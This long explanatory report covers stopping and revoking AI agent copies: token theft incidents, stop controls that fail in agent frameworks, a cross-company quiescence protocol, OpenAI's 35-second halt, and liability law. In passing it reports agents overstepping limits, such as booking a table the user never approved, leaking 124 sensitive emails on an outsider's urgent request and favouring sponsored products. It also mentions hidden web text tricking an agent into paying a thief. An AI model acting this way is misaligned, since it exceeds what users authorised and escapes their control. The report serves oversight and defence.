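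On 20 August, Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, without mentioning the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later dated the intrusion from March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly therefore gave new tokens to a system that had not been fully secured. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing malicious activity, but it would have been safer to shut out the intruder before issuing new tokens.

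The broadest withdrawal of access affected products that were probably not at fault. For ten days, Salesloft's main sales product could not record activity in Salesforce or import records from it, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Both systems kept running separately, so their records diverged. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft staff had to help each customer reconcile the data before the connection could resume.

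Salesloft had found no malicious activity in those connections, and Mandiant later found evidence only of limited reconnaissance in that part of the company. But Salesforce didn't have Mandiant's findings on 28 August, and the full extent of the theft was still emerging, so a precautionary cut was reasonable even though it proved wider than necessary. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, likewise advised firms to disconnect all Salesloft integrations and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

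Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers, went further and disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account. It issued new secrets to all of them, began replacing those secrets weekly, and then reconnected the services one at a time. It also searched the stolen support messages and found 104 of its own access tokens. Cloudflare saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens but replaced them all. Revoking Drift's access could not have made the tokens safe, because the thief already had the messages. The tokens also would not have appeared in a graph of Drift's delegations.

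A smaller mass revocation followed in June 2026. Salesforce disabled the sales application Klue Battlecards for all customers after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

Ana can take steps beforehand to make a broad cancellation less disruptive. If she keeps all 20 copies' credentials in one file, a thief who copies the file forces her to replace all 20 sets. If the credentials for A's five copies exist only at company A, a leak there means replacing only five sets. An up-to-date delegation graph would also help her work out which connections to restore after cancelling everything.

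## How can anyone know that the copies have stopped?

After deciding which copies should lose authority, an owner must still stop them and check whether they have stopped. Requests that a copy has already sent may still be waiting on another company's computer, and some can succeed after the owner's screen shows "cancelled".

### A hotel room bought after the stop

Suppose copy 7, one of the 12 that Ana keeps, is booking a room in Lisbon through a wholesaler that sells rooms at many hotels. The wholesaler queues orders and handles them a few minutes later.

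1. At 14:00, copy 7 asks the wholesaler to hold a non-refundable room that costs €360. The wholesaler reserves it for 15 minutes.
2. At 14:01, copy 7 sends a message to confirm the reservation and charge Ana's card. The wholesaler's server checks the copy's token, accepts the message and puts it in the queue.
3. At 14:02, Ana's customer cancels the trip, and she presses stop. Her software reports that it has cancelled the task and that copy 7's process has ended. She also revokes the copy's token, and the authorization server confirms this.
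4. At 14:05, a program at the wholesaler takes the message from the queue, confirms the room and charges Ana €360.

All three reports Ana received at 14:02 were true. But the wholesaler's program did not need copy 7 to be running, and it did not check the token again because the server had already checked it at 14:01.

Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang start from a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026) and explain why none of the usual signs of a successful stop is enough.

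| What Ana sees | What it tells her | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| "Task cancelled" | The service accepted her request to stop | Subtasks, and messages the task has already sent |
| "Process ended" | One program on one computer is no longer running | Jobs elsewhere, such as a scheduled purchase at midnight |
| "Token revoked" | The authorization server no longer honours that token | Other credentials obtained with it, services that rely on an earlier check, and orders they have already accepted |

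Services have good reason to treat a cancellation as a request. A hotel may already be charging the card when the cancellation arrives, and it can't promise to stop a payment that has gone through. The main standards for connecting agents to tools (the Model Context Protocol) and to one another (Agent2Agent) both treat cancellation as a request. A reply to a cancellation may therefore show little more than that the service received it.

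### Stop controls in agent software

A stop can fail even inside the owner's software. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each test was a small program that started an action, ordered it to stop or pause, and recorded whether it happened anyway. The programs contained no language model, so a failure could only come from the framework.

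In each of the six frameworks, at least one setup let an action happen after the framework had reported the cancellation. The result often depended on how the programmer had written the tool. Several frameworks could interrupt a tool that regularly handed control back to the main program, but a tool running on a separate thread kept running until it finished. Ana would see the same "cancelled" message in both cases.

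Time limits gave mixed results. One framework didn't allow a time limit on a kind of tool it couldn't interrupt, so the developer would at least discover the problem early. Another reported the timeout only after the action had taken place.

Five of the frameworks can pause and wait for a person's approval. In all five, the pause held back only one branch of the work, and an action started in parallel went ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan then ran real language models on three tasks likely to trigger this failure, and it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. It is probably much rarer in ordinary use, since the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time on a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks.

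Khan also found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, two of them about cancellation. Users can't report an action they never noticed, so this count is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

The study's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate in place, no action got past it during a pause. For Ana, such a gate would stop copy 7 from sending a new order after 14:02. It could not recall the order already in the wholesaler's queue, because that order would have passed through the gate a minute earlier.

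### A protocol for several companies

Quiescence means that withdrawn authority can no longer produce any new effect. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to establish this across several companies. The protocol applies to one grant of authority at a time, so other work can continue, even by a shared agent that has switched to another customer's authority.

Each grant has a version number. If copy 7 is working under version 4 of Ana's grant, the protocol runs as follows.

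1. Ana's system ends version 4 and records this in a permanent log. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that version 4 could reach and the list of messages that copies have sent under it and nobody has yet accounted for.
2. From then on, the system refuses to issue any new authority under version 4. Copy 7 can't obtain another token or delegate to a new subagent. The version number moves to 5, but nobody receives a version 5 grant unless Ana issues one.
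3. Every service on the list installs a barrier, which rejects any action under version 4. The service must apply it at the last point where it could still refuse. For the wholesaler, that is the moment before it confirms the room.
4. The services account for the messages in transit. Each message has its own number, and for each one the receiver has to report that it accepted the message, rejected it or let it expire.
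5. A separate program checks the signed reports from all the services and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

The third step is separate from the first because the news takes time to reach the wholesaler. Ana's system can end the grant at 14:02, but the wholesaler might not install its barrier until 14:04. When the wholesaler's program reaches copy 7's message at 14:05, the barrier rejects the order and Ana keeps her €360.

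If the queue had been shorter and the program had reached the message at 14:03, the purchase would have gone through. The wholesaler would then have to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the barrier was in place. The final answer could still be "stopped", since the old grant can't cause anything further, but Ana would know about the room and could ask for a refund. The wholesaler's log shows whether the order or the barrier came first, so nobody has to compare two companies' clocks.

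The fourth step guards against missing a message that is still in transit. Suppose the wholesaler sends the hotel an order and then reports that it has no work left. The hotel checks its inbox just before the order arrives and also reports that it has no work. Both reports are true, but the hotel is about to receive work. The services have to match sent and received messages by number, not just count them, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in the count.

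The final answer depends on the evidence.

| Answer | When the program gives it | What Ana should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every service has a barrier, and the reports account for every job and message | Rely on it for the services on the list |
| Not stopped | The reports show a job or message that could still act | Close it, or move it to other valid authority |
| Unknown | A report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another | Investigate, or limit the damage |

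If even one job is known to be active, the answer is "not stopped", even if other reports are missing. An "unknown" answer never becomes "stopped" just because time has passed, because an hour without news from the wholesaler could mean that it has nothing left to do, or that its connection is down and the order is still in the queue.

### Testing the barriers

Zhu and Wang built a version of the protocol and ran it through 17 test cases. The most important cases differed only in their controls. In each, a separate worker program started a task, acknowledged an order to cancel it, and then attempted the action anyway.

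| Controls | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Old grant ended, but no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Old grant ended and barrier in place | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart or with a program that had opened the old records | 2 | Rejected in both |

The worker had started its task before any of the controls took effect, so the difference came from the barrier, not from a well-timed cancellation. Ending the grant without a barrier was no better than cancellation at stopping work already under way.

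The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to get a second certificate for the same stop. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had expected. In the two cases with missing evidence, the answer remained "unknown".

A second program, written separately, checked the records of all 17 cases and agreed with the results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways and recomputed their digital fingerprints, so that a simple check for tampering would find nothing wrong. In one record, for example, a message appeared to have left after the grant ended. The second program rejected all 44 because the events no longer made sense together.

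These tests ran locally, without any outside service. The "actions" were entries in a file, and Zhu and Wang chose both the cases and the expected outcomes. The results show that the code follows the protocol and that the barrier is responsible for the outcomes. They don't show whether a hotel or an airline would agree to install a barrier, which is a commercial question.

There is also a proof that the program never answers "stopped" wrongly if the list of services is complete, each service enforces its barrier, and the reports are genuine and accurate. If copy 7 had also placed an order on a hotel website missing from the list, Ana could receive the answer "stopped" and still get a bill.

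### Services that give no evidence

Many services won't show Ana what work they have left or install a barrier for her. Zhu and Wang show why a better checking program can't make up for this. Suppose there are two versions of a hotel website, one with no work left and one with a delayed job that will buy a room at midnight. If both versions give Ana the same information, any program that answers "stopped" for the first will also answer "stopped" for the second, wrongly. A program that avoids this mistake can never answer "stopped" for either.

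When a service doesn't respond, Ana can sometimes set a limit elsewhere. If the website can only charge one virtual card, she can cancel the card and ask the issuer to confirm that it will refuse new charges. The midnight purchase should then fail when the website tries to take payment. But a hotel that accepts bookings without payment upfront might still hold the room and later claim a no-show fee.

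The protocol also can't undo what the copies have already done, so even a perfect answer of "stopped" covers only the future. Cancelling a confirmed room is a new action that somebody needs current authority to take, and the hotel may refuse. If a copy has already emailed a customer's passport number to a stranger, a barrier can block the next email, but the stranger will still have the number.

### How long a token can outlast its withdrawal

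Short-lived tokens are a simpler way to limit the damage. They need no reports from the services, and they stop working by themselves even if Ana's stop command never arrives. The longest time for which a service might still accept a copy's requests depends on four quantities:

- *d* is the delay before the authorization server acts on Ana's withdrawal.
- *L* is the lifetime of a token.
- *s* is the most by which the service's clock may run slow.
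- *c* is how long the service reuses an earlier answer before it asks the authorization server again.

Suppose first that the service looks only at the expiry time. In the worst case, the authorization server issues a new token just before it acts on the withdrawal, at time *d*. That token lasts for a further *L*, and a slow clock at the service can add *s*. The longest time is therefore

*d* + *L* + *s*.

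With a delay of 1 minute, a lifetime of 10 minutes and a clock that may be half a minute slow, the copy can continue for up to 11.5 minutes.

If the service also asks the authorization server whether the token is still valid, the worst case is a check just before time *d*. The service hears "valid" and relies on that answer for a further *c*. The token may expire before then, so the longest time becomes

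*d* + min(*L* + *s*, *c*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. If the service reuses answers for 2 minutes, the limit falls from 11.5 minutes to 3.

The difference grows with the number of copies. If each of Ana's 12 copies can book a €300 room every 2 minutes, each could make up to six bookings in 11.5 minutes, for a total of €21,600. In 3 minutes each could make up to two, for a total of €7,200.

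Shorter limits require more renewals and make the copies more dependent on the authorization server. Twelve copies with 10-minute tokens make 72 renewals an hour, while 1-minute tokens would require 720. With 1-minute tokens, a two-minute outage of the authorization server would stop all 12 copies in the middle of their work. For expensive purchases, the added risk of interruption is probably worth it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority, since the law weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. By that reasoning, an owner would find it hard to defend giving day-long tokens to copies that can spend thousands of euros.

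The formula has two gaps. The first is that it gives the last moment a service can accept a request, but the service may carry it out later. The wholesaler accepted copy 7's order before Ana had withdrawn anything, and even a token that expired at 14:02 would not have prevented the purchase at 14:05. If services can hold an accepted order for up to *q* minutes without another check, the last effect can come up to *q* minutes after the time the formula gives.

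A copy may also have exchanged its token for another one. If a second company's server accepts the original token in its last minute and issues a new 10-minute token without checking whether Ana has withdrawn her authority, the total time the copy can keep its access nearly doubles. That server can prevent this by giving the new token the same expiry time as the old one. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that a copy has stopped only if the service has a reliable clock, states its possible error and delay, and covers work derived from the token.

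### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists the same limit among the measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

The system works much like a token check. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which is the quantity *c* in the formula, comes from stored answers to earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to remove it.

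If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is safer for a stop system because an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling the control. But a fault in one system can also interrupt all the research that depends on it.

The 35 seconds apply to OpenAI's research work. Its public services run separately and have their own means of shutting models down. The figure also measures when a model stops producing output, which happens before all its effects end. If copy 7 ran under such a system, it could make no new decisions after 14:03, but the wholesaler would still buy the room at 14:05.

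### Bookings that bind Ana after she withdraws authority

Ana will probably have to pay for copy 7's room, because the copy sent the order at 14:01, while it still had her authority. She can avoid paying only if the wholesaler's terms let customers cancel an order that is still in the queue. An order sent after she withdrew the copy's authority raises a different problem.

Suppose Ana withdraws copy 9's authority at 14:02, but the command doesn't reach the copy. At 14:06 the copy uses an unexpired token to book a €200 room at a hotel that has taken its bookings for months. The hotel's server checks only the token's expiry time, so it accepts the booking.

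Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of authority in US law. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Either kind can bind the principal.

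An agent's actual authority and apparent authority can end at different times. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, a principal can end actual authority by telling the agent (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). Under section 3.11, this does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until a third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. Lawyers call this lingering apparent authority.

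The rules were written for people, so a court would have to decide how far they apply to a copy. If the court applied them to copy 9, the hotel would have a good case. Ana had let the copy make bookings for months, it presented a token she had authorised, and nobody had told the hotel of any change. She could owe €200 for a room she had tried to stop the copy from booking.

If Ana tells the hotel at 14:04 that copy 9 no longer acts for her, the hotel can't reasonably rely on the copy's authority at 14:06. Her notice doesn't cancel a booking the hotel accepted at 14:03, and it protects her only against those who receive it or have some other reason to know that the copy no longer acts for her. A second hotel that hears nothing until 14:30 may be able to hold her to bookings made until then.

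Ana therefore needs to know whom to tell. Her records should show which hotels and airlines copy 9 has dealt with, but a subagent may have used her name with others. A notice on her website would help only if a hotel could reasonably be expected to look there. An email to an unread address might stop very little, even if a court later accepted it as notice.

If the hotel's server runs a live check on copy 9's token and gets the response "revoked", the server can reject the booking, and the hotel has reason to know that the copy's authority has ended. Ana could also agree with regular suppliers in advance that a booking binds her only if they have checked the token within the past minute. A hotel that skipped the check would then have a much harder time arguing that it reasonably believed the copy had authority.

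If Ana died, there might be nobody to stop the copies or notify the hotels. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it, and the termination affects a third party only once that party also has notice. A copy on a server could keep booking rooms for weeks without any sign that Ana had died. If its token expired every Friday unless Ana personally renewed it, the copy would lose access to her accounts within a week.

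## Who is liable when a copy working for its owner causes harm?

A copy's expensive mistake raises three separate legal questions: whether the copy's contract binds the owner, whether the owner must pay for any harm, and whether the owner can recover the money from the provider. For example, an owner who owes nothing for an injury may still have to pay for the booking that led to it.

Suppose Ana instructs her copies to spend at most €800 on each hotel stay and to pass on customers' medical needs. Copy 7, one of the 12 she keeps, books a non-refundable stay in Lisbon for Ben, a customer with a severe nut allergy. The stay costs €1,200, including dinner, and the copy doesn't tell the hotel about the allergy. Ben eats the dinner, falls ill, and loses €9,000 in hospital bills and missed work.

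The hotel wants its €1,200, and Ben wants his €9,000. Copy 7 works only for Ana, so there is no hirer who might share the cost.

### Does Ana have to pay the hotel?

Copy 7 had no actual authority to spend €1,200, because Ana had set the limit at €800. The hotel could still rely on apparent authority if Ana's own conduct had made the purchase look normal, for example if she had paid the hotel €1,100 for an earlier booking without complaint.

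However, a court may not treat copy 7 as an agent at all. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control. The Restatement's official comments treat a computer program as an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it. On that view, copy 7 has no authority of any kind, and its order is Ana's, as if she had sent it through a web form.

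The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, leads to much the same result. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Ana therefore can't get out of the booking by showing that nobody at her agency had seen it. She would have a better argument if a thief had taken over the copy, because the hotel would then have to show that the order was hers.

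The Act also has a rule on errors, but it probably won't help Ana, because her own program made the mistake. The rule protects a person who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's program and gets no chance to correct it. If Ana herself had typed "12 nights" instead of "2" into the hotel's booking system, she might be able to cancel.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, dealt with surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other side can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A price of €1,200 would not surprise a hotel, so Ana would have to pay. If copy 7 had offered €12,000 for the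 same room, the hotel should have suspected a mistake. The Model Law is a template for legislators and binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Under all of these rules, Ana's €800 limit gives her little protection if the hotel can't see it. If the copy's token had included the limit, the hotel could hardly claim it believed the copy could spend €1,200. Ana would also lose the defence that the copy exceeded its limit if she noticed the price before the trip and let Ben go anyway, since accepting the benefit of an unauthorised deal normally ratifies it.

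Small disputes of this kind have already occurred. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant could not have known that he had only asked for a search. Banks have the same problem, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), because they may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

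Some owners pay for their AI's mistakes themselves. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. Its chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

### Does Ana have to pay Ben?

Ben hired Ana to arrange his trip, so he may be able to claim under their contract. A stranger harmed by a copy would have to rely on tort law, which provides compensation for some harms even when there is no contract. Ben could also use tort law, which offers four main routes to compensation.

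| Theory | What Ben would have to show | How it applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Copy 7 is like an employee and acted carelessly in the course of its work | Doubtful, because a copy is not a legal person |
| Negligence | Ana took too little care in setting up or supervising the copy, and this led to his illness | Depends on her tests and checks |
| Product liability | The software had a defect that led to his illness | Mainly a claim against the software's maker |
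| Strict liability | The law requires no fault for this kind of activity | Unlikely for hotel bookings |

Vicarious liability would suit Ben best. If a human assistant had left a severe allergy out of the booking, Ana would have to pay for the assistant's carelessness even if she had trained and supervised the assistant well. But the rule requires an employee who committed a wrong, and a program can't legally be negligent. A court could extend the rule by asking whether a person who left out the allergy would have been careless, and Ben would then probably win. If the court treated the copy as a tool instead, he would have to show that Ana herself was careless.

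A negligence claim would depend partly on how carefully Ana set up and tested her agent. Suppose she had recently added the instruction "keep special requests short" and never tried it on a booking with an allergy. Ben could argue that a single test would have revealed the problem. Ana would have a better defence if she had tested the instruction and used an ordinary program to compare each booking with the customer's medical notes. She might also argue that Ben should have told the waiter about the allergy. In many places, a court that agreed would reduce his compensation.

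A Canadian case shows how such a claim can succeed. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after they had travelled. Another page on the airline's website said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the discount. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

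The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its own carelessness, so the decision doesn't establish that a company is liable for its software in the way it is liable for an employee. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts.

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves other defenses open, so Ana could still argue that she took reasonable care, that the omission didn't cause Ben's illness, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

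The provider is more exposed under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence despite a court order, the court presumes the product was defective.

Ben could claim for his illness under the directive, but only if the software was defective. It may have been defective if copy 7 left out the allergy despite a clear instruction. If Ana had told it to keep requests short and it left out the allergy for that reason, the software may have worked as it should. Ana couldn't recover the €1,200 under the directive, which covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Software marketed before the cut-off remains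 under the older rules, which did not clearly cover software.

Strict liability in the wider sense applies to activities such as blasting, where even great care leaves a serious risk. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm, careless or not. Booking hotels is not that kind of activity, although some agents do more dangerous work.

### How far does agency law help?

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong when someone relies on an AI agent. The agent may have information its user doesn't, have too much discretion, or serve someone else's interests. Ana has the same problems with human assistants, and the usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

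Desai and Riedl also start from agency law but argue that applying it directly is "not the best way" to understand or manage AI agents. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for ways to prevent them. One is the API, the fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. If the hotel's API refused any booking with an empty allergy field, copy 7 could not have left the question out, regardless of what it had learned about loyalty or care. They also want developers to train agents to respect duties such as avoiding conflicts of interest.

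In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues make three arguments against treating these programs as legal agents at all.

- Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does.
- AI agents can't reliably fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In one study they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after someone other than the owner made an urgent request.
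- The usual sanctions have no effect, because an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

The argument about sanctions is a convincing reason not to hold copy 7 itself liable, but a weaker reason not to make Ana pay. She has money to lose, and the prospect of paying Ben gives her a reason to test her instructions. Employers' liability already works partly this way. A victim often sues the employer because the employee has too little money.

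A stronger objection is that Ana controls only part of the system. She can rewrite her instructions, but she can't inspect or retrain the model. If her wording caused the omission, it seems fair for her to pay. If the model ignored a clear instruction, making her pay puts pressure on the person least able to fix the problem, unless she can pass the cost on to the provider.

### Can Ana recover the money from the provider?

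The provider's contract is the first place to look. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If Ana's contract has such a limit and she paid €1,200 in the past year, she could recover at most €1,200 of Ben's €9,000 and would have to pay the other €7,800 herself. Some contracts don't cover who is responsible when an agent errs. Vogel describes a simulated crisis, run by the non-profit EqualAI with senior executives, in which the imaginary company's vendor contracts had this gap.

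If Ana sues without a contract that helps her, she needs to show that the provider's part of the system caused the omission. Cheong and colleagues note that several companies may have shaped an agent's behaviour and that few of them leave evidence of what they contributed. The user may also have no contract with most of them. Ana could strengthen her case by running the same booking many times without her own instructions. If the copies still dropped the allergy, her wording probably didn't cause the omission.

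Ana would also have a better claim if the provider had profited at her expense. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human agent who took a secret commission would have to hand it to the principal. If copy 7 chose the €1,200 hotel because the hotel paid the provider, she would want the same remedy from the provider, but a court would first have to find that the provider owed her a duty of loyalty.

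Ben might also sue the provider directly. In a similar US case, Mobley v. Workday, the job applicant Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let the claim proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

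The "agent" in that case is Workday, a company with assets, so the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The ruling also rests on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so Ben would need a different legal basis. But the case shows that a supplier can sometimes face claims from a person its software harms, even when a customer was the one using it.

### What if a copy empties the owner's bank account?

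Sometimes the owner is the victim. If Ana's copy sends her savings to the wrong account, she will want her bank to refund her, but several large US banks have recently changed their terms to make such refunds harder to get.

In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. Citi cautions customers against giving such agents access to their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. The same applies if the agent's software leaks the password and somebody else uses it. The section doesn't cover AI tools that Citi provides, so a customer's risk can depend on whose software made the mistake.

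According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a commentary on a TechCrunch report, PNC changed its terms in the same week and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. Wells Fargo announced in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that from 24 November it may treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as coming directly from the customer.

Much of this extends older rules about people. An earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* didn't mention AI but made customers responsible for transfers by anyone they shared a password with, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization". The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated transactions by someone the customer had appointed as authorised, even if the customer "did not want or intend" them, and required the customer to supervise that person.

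US law limits what such terms can do. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, gives a customer refund rights when someone makes a transfer without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A bank can't take away the customer's rights under the rule by contract. But if the customer gave someone the card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

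Suppose Ana gives a copy the password to her personal account.

| What happens | Under Citi's terms | Under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The copy pays the wrong person | Ana bears the loss | Probably the same, because she gave the copy access |
| She tells the bank to refuse the copy's transfers, but it makes another | The section has no exception for this | The bank should normally bear the loss |
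| A thief steals the password from the agent's provider and uses it | Ana bears the loss | The bank probably bears most of it, because she never gave the thief access |
| Hidden text on a web page tricks the copy into paying a thief | Ana bears the loss | Unclear |

The gap is biggest in the stolen password case. If the thief takes $5,000 and Ana reports it within two business days of learning of the theft, Regulation E limits her loss to $50. If she waits longer, the limit rises to $500, and she can lose everything the thief takes more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft. Under Citi's terms she would lose the full $5,000 however quickly she called, so that part of the terms is probably unenforceable for personal accounts.

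The hidden text is harder to classify. The bank would argue that the copy made the transfer and that Ana had given it access. She would reply that the thief made the transfer. Regulation E also refers to a "person" to whom the customer gave access, and a copy isn't a person. But that may not help her, because a court could conclude that she made the transfer herself with a faulty tool.

The regulation doesn't protect Ana's business account. For many business transfers, US law lets a bank leave the loss with the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that they had agreed on. Citi's terms ask customers to agree in advance that its procedures are reasonable. An owner who runs many copies for work may therefore have less protection than one who uses a single copy to pay household bills.

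Banks have a fair reason to be cautious about AI agents, since they can't see what a customer told an agent to do. They also have a commercial reason. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Citi said in October that it didn't let any outside agents log in. Bank of America said its restrictions would remain until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

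In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting AI agent losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Do 12 copies have one accident or 12?

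Suppose the instruction to keep requests short makes all 12 copies leave allergies out of their requests on the same day. Twelve customers fall ill, and each loses €9,000. Ana has liability insurance, but the amount it pays depends on whether this was one "occurrence" or 12.

Let *n* be the number of copies, *x* the loss each one causes, *D* the deductible that Ana pays on each occurrence, and *M* the most the insurer pays for each. If *x* is larger than *D*, and there is no lower annual limit, the insurer pays

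- min(*M*, *nx* − *D*) if the errors make up one occurrence
- *n* × min(*M*, *x* − *D*) if there are *n* occurrences.

If the insurer counts each error separately, it pays nothing when *x* is smaller than *D*. The following results are for a deductible of €2,000 and a limit of €50,000.

| Loss per copy | Total loss | Insurer pays for one occurrence | Insurer pays for 12 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
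| €9,000 | €108,000 | €50,000 | €84,000 |
| €1,500 | €18,000 | €16,000 | €0 |

If the losses are large, Ana would want them counted as 12 occurrences, because each occurrence has its own limit. If they are small, she would want them counted as one, so that she pays the deductible only once. The insurer would prefer the opposite in each case.

If the wording of the policy doesn't settle the matter, most US courts count causes instead of victims. In Michigan Chemical v. American Home Assurance (1984), a company had shipped a toxic flame retardant in place of an ingredient for animal feed, and the contaminated feed harmed livestock on many farms. A federal appeals court counted the mistaken shipments, not the farmers' claims.

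In Ana's case, the equivalent of a shipment could be her instruction, which would mean one occurrence, or each copy's booking, which would mean 12. One occurrence seems the better answer when a single sentence misled every copy, since the bookings would all have been correct without it. Twelve would make more sense if the copies had made unrelated mistakes on the same day. The count could also change if Ana heard about the first illness and left the copies running, because an insurer could then argue that her decision to continue was a separate cause of the later illnesses.

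To prove a common cause, Ana would need records of what each copy read. It would be simpler to agree beforehand on a clause stating whether errors from the same model or instructions count as one occurrence.

### Is it negligent to start many unsupervised copies?

A travel agency with 12 clerks isn't careless just because it has 12, and the same should be true of copies. But more copies can turn a precaution that was optional into one that a careful owner would take. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

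*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a new instruction has a 5% chance of making copies omit allergy information, and each affected copy would cause a loss of €9,000. Testing the instruction costs €600 and would reliably reveal the problem.

- With one copy, *P* × *L* = 0.05 × €9,000 = €450, so Ana could reasonably skip the test.
- With 12 copies, *P* × *L* = 0.05 × €108,000 = €5,400, and skipping it would be hard to defend.

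The 12 copies share the same instruction, so one test covers them all. Adding copies increases the possible loss but not the effort of testing. Supervision, however, takes more of Ana's time with each copy. If she can properly supervise 10 copies and runs 12, Ben's lawyer will point to the extra two. That would be weak evidence against her if the copies could only search for hotels, but much stronger if they could make non-refundable bookings for people with medical needs.

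Ana would also find it hard to argue that she expected to notice mistakes quickly. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025, compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record suggests that waiting for an alarm is a poor way to supervise agents, though it doesn't show how often they fail, because it doesn't count the agents that worked properly.

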